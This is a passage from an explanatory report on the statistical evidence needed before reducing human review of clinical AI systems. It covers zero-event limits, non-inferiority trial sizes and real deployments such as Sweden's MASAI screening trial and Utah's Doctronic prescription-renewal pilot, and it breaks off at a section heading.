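The AI had to catch 95.4% of abnormal X-rays to match the reports' rate of critical misses (1.1%), although the reports caught only 87.2% of abnormal X-rays. A hospital that required only equal sensitivity would have doubled the critical misses. "Critical" included findings that would make the radiologist phone the referring doctor at once. Plesner suggested in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation, which the AI does not.

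The 95.4% threshold is a rough guide because it depends on matching just 14 critical misses, and the researchers found it using the same X-rays they used to measure the AI's performance. Plesner wants a prospective test before hospitals widely adopt such a threshold.

### When no serious error has appeared

Serious errors are rare, so a study may not find any. Let p be the true rate of serious errors. The chance that one case is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

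(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, and gives it for samples of more than 30.

Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment had 76 patients. Even if the AI had made no dangerous errors, its true error rate could still be about 4%. No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 AMIE chats, but up to 3% of such chats could still need stopping. With 250 cases and no dangerous errors, the rate could still be 1.2%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error, and at exactly that rate a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year would still have 50 such errors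 annually.

A safe system can easily fail this test. If its true rate of serious errors is 1 in 3,000, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one. The next table shows what happens when errors appear.

| Serious errors found | Upper limit after 3,000 cases | Cases needed to exclude 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 per 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 per 1,000 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 2.1 per 1,000 | 6,300 |
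| 3 | 2.6 per 1,000 | 7,750 |

Researchers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 3,000 cases but are willing to extend to 4,740 after one error, in the hope of finding no more, a system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

The rule also assumes that follow-up finds every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" claim to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. A patient whom the AI wrongly sends home may die in another hospital, and the first hospital may record the case as free of error. If follow-up finds only half of the serious errors, 3,000 cases with no known error rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 500, rather than above 1 in 1,000.

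The upper limit for a subgroup depends on how many patients are in it. If 60 of the 3,000 patients were on dialysis, the limit for dialysis patients is 5%. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 dialysis patients, which means a study of 150,000 patients if 2% are on dialysis. Each limit also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with ten separate subgroups, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%.

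Independence between cases also matters. An AI that misreads images from one type of scanner will repeat the mistake on every patient scanned with it, so 3,000 error-free cases from a hospital with a different type of scanner provide no evidence about that fault.

### Comparing reduced review with current care

An upper limit on the rate of harm doesn't show whether patients would be worse off than they are now. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculates that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients given methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, would exclude a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such problems were expected in these patients even without the drug, so the study included a control group.

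Researchers can compare full and reduced review in a non-inferiority trial by randomly assigning patients to one or the other and counting the bad outcomes in each group. Before the trial starts, they set the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in bad outcomes they will accept. Reduced review passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below that margin. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, an interval from −0.3 to +0.4 passes and one from −0.3 to +0.7 fails, although both include zero.

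Choosing a margin is partly a value judgement. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft written for drug trials, calls for a clinical reason why the extra risk is acceptable. It rejects margins chosen to keep the trial to a feasible size. It also bars researchers from planning a wider margin because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages. On that principle, a hospital couldn't plan to accept more missed clots because it hopes to save doctors' time. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* is less strict, describing the margin as a loss that is acceptable given benefits such as lower costs.

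Researchers in screening and cancer imaging have also set different margins in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, allowed the AI's sensitivity to be up to 5 percentage points below the first human reader's and described this as strict by the standards of earlier research. An AI could still pass while missing almost five more cancers in every hundred. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* set no margin for sensitivity, because that would mean accepting additional missed cancers. It allowed specificity to fall by 5 or 10 points instead, so reducing radiologists' work would mean more biopsies. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review of published trials, found that nearly all stated a margin but only half justified its size.

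### How large the trial has to be

If p is the rate of bad outcomes under both arrangements, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 means that an arrangement worse by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 means that an equally safe one has an 80% chance. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome and the margin is half a percentage point, the trial needs about 12,300 patients per group.

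That figure applies only if patients' outcomes are independent. A trial that assigns clinicians instead of patients to groups needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity, with 0 meaning none. The required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, where m is the number of patients per clinician. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.89, so each group needs about 23,300 patients and 260 clinicians.

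| Bad outcomes under current care | Margin | Patients per group, independent | Patients per group, clustered by clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 3,100 | 5,800 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 12,300 | 23,300 |
| 2% | 0.25 points | 49,200 | 93,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 62,700 | 118,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. The correlation matters nearly as much and is hard to know in advance. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the second row would rise to about 67,000 patients per group. Recruiting more clinicians with fewer patients each reduces that number. With 30 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, about 15,900 patients per group would be enough, but the trial would need twice as many clinicians.

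A Swedish breast screening trial recruited enough women for a comparison on this scale, but few hospitals see that many patients with one condition.

### "No significant difference"

Smaller trials often report no significant difference between groups. Suppose 10 of 500 patients have a bad outcome with review and 15 of 500 without it. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 percentage points better without review to 2.9 points worse. The result is compatible with either a slight benefit from removing review or more than twice as many bad outcomes.

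Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial in which researchers made this mistake when comparing a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited only 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* reports that the error remains common despite repeated warnings.

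Researchers usually can't fix such a trial by choosing a margin afterwards, because they might pick one that the result happens to meet. For example, the interval in Agweyu and colleagues' Kenyan trial would have met a half-point margin. But they designed the trial to look for a benefit, and it tested adding AI to clinicians' work, not removing review.

Careless conduct is also more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial than in a trial looking for a benefit. In a trial looking for a benefit, carelessness tends to hide the benefit, so a useless treatment still fails. In a non-inferiority trial, the European Medicines Agency warns, anything that makes the groups look alike makes a false pass more likely. Suppose that removing review raises bad outcomes from 2.0% to 2.8%, but clinicians in the no-review group still check a random half of their cases. That group's rate will be about 2.4%, so with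 enough patients the trial could meet a margin of half a percentage point even though the true increase is 0.8 points. A false pass also becomes more likely if clinicians in the review group approve everything without reading it. A trial of reduced review therefore has to record which clinicians reviewed which cases.

### Getting more from fewer cases

Researchers need far fewer cases if they compare both arrangements on the same patients. In this paired design, only cases where the two arrangements give different results affect the comparison. If each arrangement leads to a serious error in 2% of cases, and just one of them does in 1% of cases, testing for the half-point margin takes about 3,100 cases in total, compared with 24,600 in total for two separate groups.

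*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* shows how high expected agreement between AI and human readers can reduce the number of cases needed. The researchers expected an AI workflow and the usual two human readers to agree on 95% of confirmed cancers. They calculated that 65 cancers would be enough to test a margin of 10% of the usual detection rate, and ended up with 106. They also assumed that the AI workflow would find slightly more cancers than the readers. If they had expected slightly fewer, they would have needed a larger sample. Because most women who attend screening have no cancer, finding even 65 cancers means screening thousands of women.

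A paired study compares two decisions about the same patient, but if one is to send the patient home and the other is to keep them in, only one can be carried out. Experts then have to judge what the other would have led to.

A hospital that already reviews every AI output can collect paired data during normal work by saving each output before and after review. Independent experts then judge only the outputs that reviewers changed. If reviewers change 5% of 20,000 outputs, the experts have 1,000 cases to judge. Their judgments show how many errors the reviewers corrected and how many they introduced. An error that a reviewer approved would reach the patient with or without review, so leaving it out doesn't affect the difference in errors between reviewed and unreviewed outputs.

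Checking only the cases where AI and clinician disagreed understates the total risk. In the embolism example, the AI missed 10 clots and the doctors missed 20, including 5 that both missed. Experts who looked only at disagreements would find just 5 of the AI's 10 misses. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* graded decisions against a reference standard covering 39 months, and follow-up of that length can reveal cancers that both the AI and the human readers missed. A hospital could also have experts check a random sample of the cases where AI and clinician agreed. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 of these cases would put the error rate among agreed cases below about 1%.

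Researchers can also save effort by checking more of the cases where errors are likely, then weighting the results by each group's share of ordinary work. Suppose difficult cases make up 10% of a hospital's cases, and experts check 500 difficult and 500 routine ones. They find 10 serious errors in the difficult group (2%) and 1 in the routine group (0.2%). The raw error rate is 1.1%, but the estimated rate for the hospital is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38%.

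The correction works only if the hospital knows the true share of difficult cases and picks at random within each group. It also gives so much weight to a few routine cases that one more error among them would raise the hospital's estimated rate from 0.38% to 0.56%. So this design is good for learning how a system fails, but a hospital would still have to check many routine cases to show that they are safe, and those are the ones it would most like to stop reviewing.

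### When the model, the prompt or the patients change

All these calculations assume that future cases will be like the ones in the study. Drug trials rely on a similar assumption, that an older treatment still works as well as it did in past trials. The European Medicines Agency calls this the constancy assumption and warns that changes in patients, diagnosis or other care can make it false. With AI, the product itself can change too.

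Wu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 specialist-approved variants of the cases in their NOHARM benchmark. The variants had details that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, although the lookup tools declined less than the general LLMs. A prompt asking for a complete plan helped the general LLMs but made the lookup tools worse. A hospital that rewrites its prompt therefore can't assume that the new one is at least as safe, even if it looks like an obvious improvement.

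After an update, the hospital can still use its old evidence if it runs the new version on the old cases and has experts judge the answers that changed. If 2,970 of 3,000 answers stay the same in substance, the experts have only 30 to check. But this can't show how clinicians will react to the new version, or how the new version will handle patients unlike those in the old set. The developer may also have trained the new version on some of the old cases. And the hospital has to know that an update has happened, which is difficult with a product like OpenEvidence that has no version number.

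A hospital with 20 suitable patients a day needs 150 days to enrol 3,000. If the supplier changes the model every three months, the hospital will never finish a study of one version.

Using the system on a different mix of patients weakens the evidence most for groups that were small in the original study. If a kidney unit adopts the system because of the 3,000 clean cases, of which 60 were dialysis patients, the limit for its dialysis patients is 5%, not 0.1%.

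### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding more evidence can also harm patients. Altman and Bland give the example of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Taken together, 24 trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but only 5 of the trials found a significant effect individually, and doctors took a long time to appreciate the treatment's value.

Wu and colleagues also ask what the AI's harm should be compared with. They found that even the worst system's advice was less risky than doing nothing. If a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, imperfect advice today may be safer.

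Statisticians have criticised the rule of three on related grounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that it gives a pessimistic limit, which can mislead people who use it to compare options. A system with no errors in 300 cases has an upper limit of 1% on its error rate, so it may look more dangerous than one with a known error rate of 0.5%, though it may well be safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using everything known about the risk rather than deliberately cautious limits, which can lead to bad decisions.

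Suppose current care causes 4 serious harms per 1,000 patients, partly because patients wait for a reviewer. An AI without review would probably cause 2 but might cause 10. If the chance of the bad case is 20%, the expected harm without review is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 per 1,000, compared with 4 under current care. A hospital that insisted on 95% confidence that removing review reduces harm would keep the reviewer. That choice would cause more harm on average, although the hospital could still have good reason to collect more data before deciding. The 20% is the least reliable part of this calculation, because somebody has to estimate it from earlier studies and judgement, and a company selling the AI would probably choose a lower number.

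The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the AI. If a hospital has no radiologist on duty overnight, an X-ray might otherwise go unread until the day shift. When a radiologist is available, the alternative is the radiologist's report, and evidence that the AI is better than leaving an X-ray unread doesn't justify doing without that report.

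## Where has oversight already been reduced, and on what evidence?

The strongest evidence that less human review can be safe comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

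| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. If each mammogram usually gets two readings, those in the AI group got about 1.1 on average, so nearly nine in ten had a single reader.

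An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Counting these cancers largely avoids verification bias. Women with normal mammograms don't get biopsies, so a study that ended on the day of screening would not find the cancers that screening missed. Many of those cancers later cause symptoms, whatever the AI's score was. Some interval cancers grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at screening, but randomisation should spread these evenly between the groups.

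The trial's non-inferiority margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit was only just within the margin. The interval corresponds to between 70 fewer and 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial shows that the new arrangement is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, which is what a hospital needs to know before it removes a reader.

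The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but it may also lead others to be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how often each happens.

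A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, so the trial supports going from two readers to one but provides no data on screening without a reader. The researchers could get a first estimate of the cancers that a programme without readers would probably miss by counting those that single readers found in mammograms with low AI scores.

### Systems that act without case-by-case review

Several systems reduce oversight further than MASAI did, affecting a patient's care before any clinician has looked at the case. The table compares them with MASAI and includes the final stage Utah plans for the prescription system Doctronic.

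| System | Review removed | Patients | Main evidence | Remaining safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Second reader, for most mammograms | Women attending screening | Randomised trial | A radiologist reads every image |
| IDx-DR | Specialist's reading of eye photographs | Adults with diabetes and no known eye disease | Prospective accuracy study | Referral after a positive or unreadable result; repeat testing |
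| DERM | Dermatologist's assessment of lesions the AI classifies as benign | Adults referred urgently for suspected skin cancer | Accuracy studies and data from clinical use | A dermatologist sees the other patients |
| ChestLink | Radiologist's report on X-rays the AI classifies as normal | People having a chest X-ray | Studies of past X-rays | A radiologist reports the rest |
| UpDoc | Clinician's approval of each insulin dose | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Small trial of a similar system | Clinicians set targets and limits |
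| Doctronic (planned) | Physician's approval of each renewal | Utah residents on about 190 drugs | Urgent-care comparison; early pilot data | Referral of doubtful cases; monthly checks of a sample |

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, an AI system that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it prospectively on 900 people at ten US primary care sites. A specialist reading centre set the reference standard using wider photographs and a retinal scan that the AI did not receive. IDx-DR's sensitivity was about 87% and its specificity about 90%, which met targets the researchers had set in advance.

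IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, which would be unacceptable for a clot in the lung, but retinopathy usually develops over years, and a patient whom the AI wrongly clears should be tested again within about a year. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, and for them the AI adds a test they would otherwise miss. IDx-DR is therefore weaker evidence for removing a specialist who already examines patients.

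England's National Health Service uses DERM, an AI made by the British company Skin Analytics, to assess magnified photographs of skin lesions. A hospital can have a dermatologist check the lesions that DERM classifies as benign, or can discharge those patients on the AI's result alone. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the service, supported using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Missed cancers are the hardest to measure because doctors seldom biopsy lesions that look harmless. A hospital could count them by checking cancer registries for discharged patients, much as the Swedish researchers counted interval cancers.

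ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. When Plesner and colleagues tested it on past X-rays from Danish hospitals, it identified 99.1% of the abnormal ones, but it would have reported only 120 of the 1,529 X-rays (7.8%) on its own. Its high confidence threshold limits both the risk to patients and the work saved. The evidence is still retrospective, and the AI's critical misses in Plesner's later study are a reason to test prospectively.

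UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it in 2025, and Hindustan Times reports that it can withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help. The clinician oversees dosing by setting limits in advance, and a dose outside them should never reach the patient. The system's safety depends on those limits and on whether patients report their blood sugar correctly. In a Stanford trial of a similar voice assistant, published by Nayak and colleagues in 2023, 16 of the 32 participants used the assistant. Even if none of the 16 had suffered a dangerous drop in blood sugar, the true rate of such drops could have been as high as 17%.

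### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's system is meant to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal law don't technically allow an AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

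The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the drug against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and whether the drug is working. If guidelines support a renewal, the system sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

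The agreement cuts physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The first phase covers 250 patients in all, according to the agreement and the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review instead reported 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews because the drug list has at least nine classes. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients is an average of little more than one per drug.

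If 250 patients had no serious errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1.2%. With 1,250 patients, the limit would be 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. Neither limit applies to the riskier drugs on the list. If 5 of the first 250 patients took the anticoagulant apixaban and all five renewals were correct, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 45%. The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach.

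### What 500 urgent-care cases can show

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's two chief executives are among the study's authors. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%.

The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the plans in only 4, so at least 91 patients had a different diagnosis and a matching plan. That can happen in urgent care, where rest and fluids suit many infections, but the study may also have defined alignment loosely. In either case, the result can't show that the AI would distinguish between patients who need different treatment.

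The sample is small for judging safety as well. Four mismatches in 500 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.0% for the mismatch rate. The study also uses the clinician's opinion as its reference standard, so a mistake that both the AI and the clinician made counts as agreement.

A larger problem is that urgent care differs from renewing a prescription. An urgent-care patient describes a new complaint. For a renewal, the main question is whether something has changed since a doctor chose the drug, and the patient may not know. Someone taking metformin for diabetes can feel well while their kidneys fail, and kidney failure makes the drug dangerous.

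Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that urgent care and the renewal of long-term drugs are not interchangeable. It also lists what a pharmacy record can leave out, including blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still active. The office says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring blood tests for four drugs on the list.

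The officials reply, reasonably, that ordinary renewals are often superficial too. Covering clinicians approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own record. One estimate in the memorandum is that about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and some of them may stop taking a useful drug. For those patients, Doctronic's renewals should be compared with no renewal at all. The comparison is less favourable for a patient whose doctor would have checked their kidney function, and nobody has yet published how many of Doctronic's users are in each group.

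### The pilot's first results

In May 2026, Utah released figures from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table scales the results to 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests, of 1,000 |
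|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a blood test | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. In about 22 of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician would have approved without more information.

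The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only the disagreements. A second review of the 655 renewals that the first physician approved could have lowered the number of approvals but not raised it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they saw only the information that the AI had collected. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that the state has started an independent evaluation. The slides also report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is fair evidence that the AI's decisions are not unusual, but it doesn't show which renewals were safe.

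The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that about three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. It also says the office does not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence about the AI alone, because a physician had to authorise every prescription and would have stopped some errors.

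Physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal in August, seven months after the launch. If the AMA resolution on independent renewals refers to Doctronic, it describes the plan rather than current practice. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement late, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because physicians were reviewing every renewal. That argument will no longer apply once phase two begins.

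The accounts of phase two also conflict. The agreement requires physicians to review all decisions for 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. If reviewers found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.3% after a full review, or 3% after a check of 100 patients.

Utah has meanwhile tightened the rules for some drugs. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. It also proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban and two other blood thinners, and that patients on them see a physician at about 90 days. The state's slides report that one drug has been removed from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) later reported that two had been removed. Several clinical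 experts had reviewed and approved the original list, so the outside critics found risks that the first review had accepted.

### Utah's newer pilots

In October 2026, Utah allowed an app from Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, and then spot-checks at least 10% a month. Fewer prescriptions are reviewed than for Doctronic, but the risks are also lower, because the app can choose only among eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Even if the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That may be tolerable if the usual error causes skin irritation, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

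Two other companies began pilots at the same time. August AI's system renews existing prescriptions and screens patients for suicidal thoughts, while Expect Fitness creates pelvic floor exercise plans (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). HealthDay reports that both must get written approval before they reduce human review. The two renewal pilots could produce useful evidence if Utah measured them in the same way, because a fault that appeared in both would probably come from the pharmacy records they share.

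### What the better-supported cases share

MASAI and IDx-DR have the best evidence of these cases. In both, the AI does one narrow task with one kind of image. Researchers enrolled people as they came for testing and compared the results with a standard other than the opinion of a clinician who had seen the AI's answer. Patients whose disease is missed also have a way back to a clinician in both cases.

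A route back to a physician matters most when the AI is wrong but doesn't flag its answer as uncertain. A woman whose breast cancer was missed can see her doctor about a lump, or the cancer can be found at her next screening, whatever score the AI gave her. Doctronic's main route depends partly on the AI, which has to flag a case as difficult before passing it on. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, but they may have no reason to if the missing fact is an abnormal blood test at another clinic. The physician visits that the memorandum proposes for patients on blood thinners are a better safeguard because they happen on a fixed date, whether or not the AI has detected a problem.

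Renewing prescriptions is also a broader task than recognising one disease in one kind of photograph, as IDx-DR does. The renewal system makes only one kind of decision, but that decision depends on different facts for each of about 190 drugs.

Open-ended diagnosis in hospital is even further from the better-supported cases. A breathless patient could have a clot, pneumonia, heart failure, anaemia or several of these together, and the AI would have to choose which tests to order before it had any results to interpret. Many patients leave without a diagnosis that researchers could use as a reference standard. There is also less time to catch errors. A screening programme can wait two years to count its missed cancers, and most of those women will still be treatable, but a patient sent home with a large clot may die that night. An error rate that is safe in screening can therefore be much too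 high in an emergency department.

Some hospital tasks are closer to screening, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, particularly for outpatients whose doctor will see them again. A hospital could test reduced review of these X-rays as the Swedish researchers did, by randomly assigning patients to full or reduced review and counting the serious diagnoses that emerge over the following months.

The same design could in principle work for open-ended diagnosis. Researchers could count deaths, emergency operations and unplanned returns to hospital in both groups instead of settling every diagnosis. With groups the size of MASAI's and the 2% rate of bad outcomes assumed earlier, such a trial could test a margin of a quarter of a percentage point if patients' outcomes were independent. But the researchers would first need good reason to believe that removing review was safe enough to try on those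 patients, and scores on written cases are weak evidence of that.

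## How could oversight be reduced in stages, and who may decide it?

A hospital can reduce human review in stages, collecting evidence at each stage and restoring review if the results get worse. Suppose a hospital takes 40,000 outpatient chest X-rays a year and radiologists report all of them. The hospital wants an AI to report the normal ones without a radiologist. The AI would clear 30% of the X-rays, or about 1,000 a month, and radiologists would still report the rest.

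The hospital first measures how often its radiologists miss something that needs urgent action. It then decides to accept at most 2 such critical misses per 1,000 X-rays that the AI clears. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Stage | What happens | Evidence that permits the next stage | Finding that sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on local records | The AI reads the hospital's past X-rays | Critical misses within the limit on every type of scanner | Too many misses on one scanner or in one patient group |
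| Silent trial | The AI reads new X-rays, but nobody treating the patients sees its output | No more than 6 critical misses among 6,000 cleared X-rays | More than 6 misses, or frequent failures to process images |
| Review of every output | Radiologists see the AI's answer and approve or change it | Radiologists catch most planted errors and find few real ones | Real misses above the limit, or radiologists overlook most planted errors |
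| Randomised comparison | Half of the cleared X-rays get no radiologist's report | Harm from missed disease stays within the non-inferiority margin | The trial fails to meet the margin, or its safety committee stops it |
| Review of a sample and flagged cases | Radiologists read every X-ray the AI doesn't clear and a random 30% of those it does | A year without reaching the trigger for full review | Three critical misses in the sample within three months |
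| Autonomous use within stated limits | The AI's normal reports are final for certain patients, scanners and one software version | No further stage; a smaller audit continues | Two critical misses in the audit within three months, or a new scanner or version |

If the system fails in either of the first two stages, it goes back to the manufacturer. If it fails later, radiologists resume reviewing every output while the hospital investigates.

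### Before the AI affects any patient

Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, calls testing an AI system on a hospital's own patients "nonnegotiable" in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. He cites the Epic sepsis model, whose maker had reported much better results than researchers at Michigan found. Testing on past X-rays is an easy way to reject a bad system, but for the reasons given earlier it can't show that a good one will work on new patients.

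In a silent trial, radiologists report each new X-ray without seeing the AI's result. This is the best time to count the AI's misses, because the reports are independent of its answers. Six critical misses among 6,000 cleared X-rays would put the upper 95% limit on the critical miss rate just under 2 per 1,000. The hospital would need about six months to collect that many cleared X-rays. It would also have to follow the patients' later diagnoses, because the count leaves out anything that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

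A silent trial raises an ethical problem when the AI is right and the radiologist is wrong. If the AI marks a collapsed lung that the report doesn't mention, somebody should act on it. The hospital could have a doctor outside the treating team review serious disagreements every day and phone the referring doctor when necessary.

### From full review to a randomised comparison

Once radiologists can see the AI's answer, few corrections can mean either that the AI is usually right or that the radiologists have stopped looking closely. If the AI makes one critical miss per 1,000 cleared X-rays, the whole department would have only about one to catch each month.

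The hospital can test how closely radiologists are looking by adding old X-rays with known disease, wrongly labelled as normal, to their worklist. A low number of corrections is reassuring if the radiologists catch 45 of 50 such X-rays, but it is little evidence that the AI is accurate if they catch only 15. A low catch rate would also mean that review protects patients less than the hospital had assumed, which weakens the case for keeping it in its present form.

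The hospital should randomise only the X-rays that the AI clears, since radiologists report the others in both groups. If removing review caused one extra missed diagnosis per 1,000 cleared X-rays, the excess across all X-rays would be only 0.3 per 1,000, which is much harder to detect. If, as assumed earlier, 2% of patients have bad outcomes and the margin is half a percentage point, the trial would take this hospital about two years. Several hospitals together could finish sooner and would cover more types of scanner.

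The main outcome could be serious disease that doctors diagnose within a year and that was already visible on the X-ray. Independent radiologists would judge whether it was visible without knowing which group the patient was in. A trial in outpatients wouldn't support using the AI alone in the emergency department.

A hospital that uses an AI autonomously has to limit that use with rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence. The booking system could send a radiologist every X-ray of a child or a patient with a history of cancer, and every X-ray from an untested scanner, even if the AI classifies it as normal with complete confidence.

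### How to find errors after review is cut

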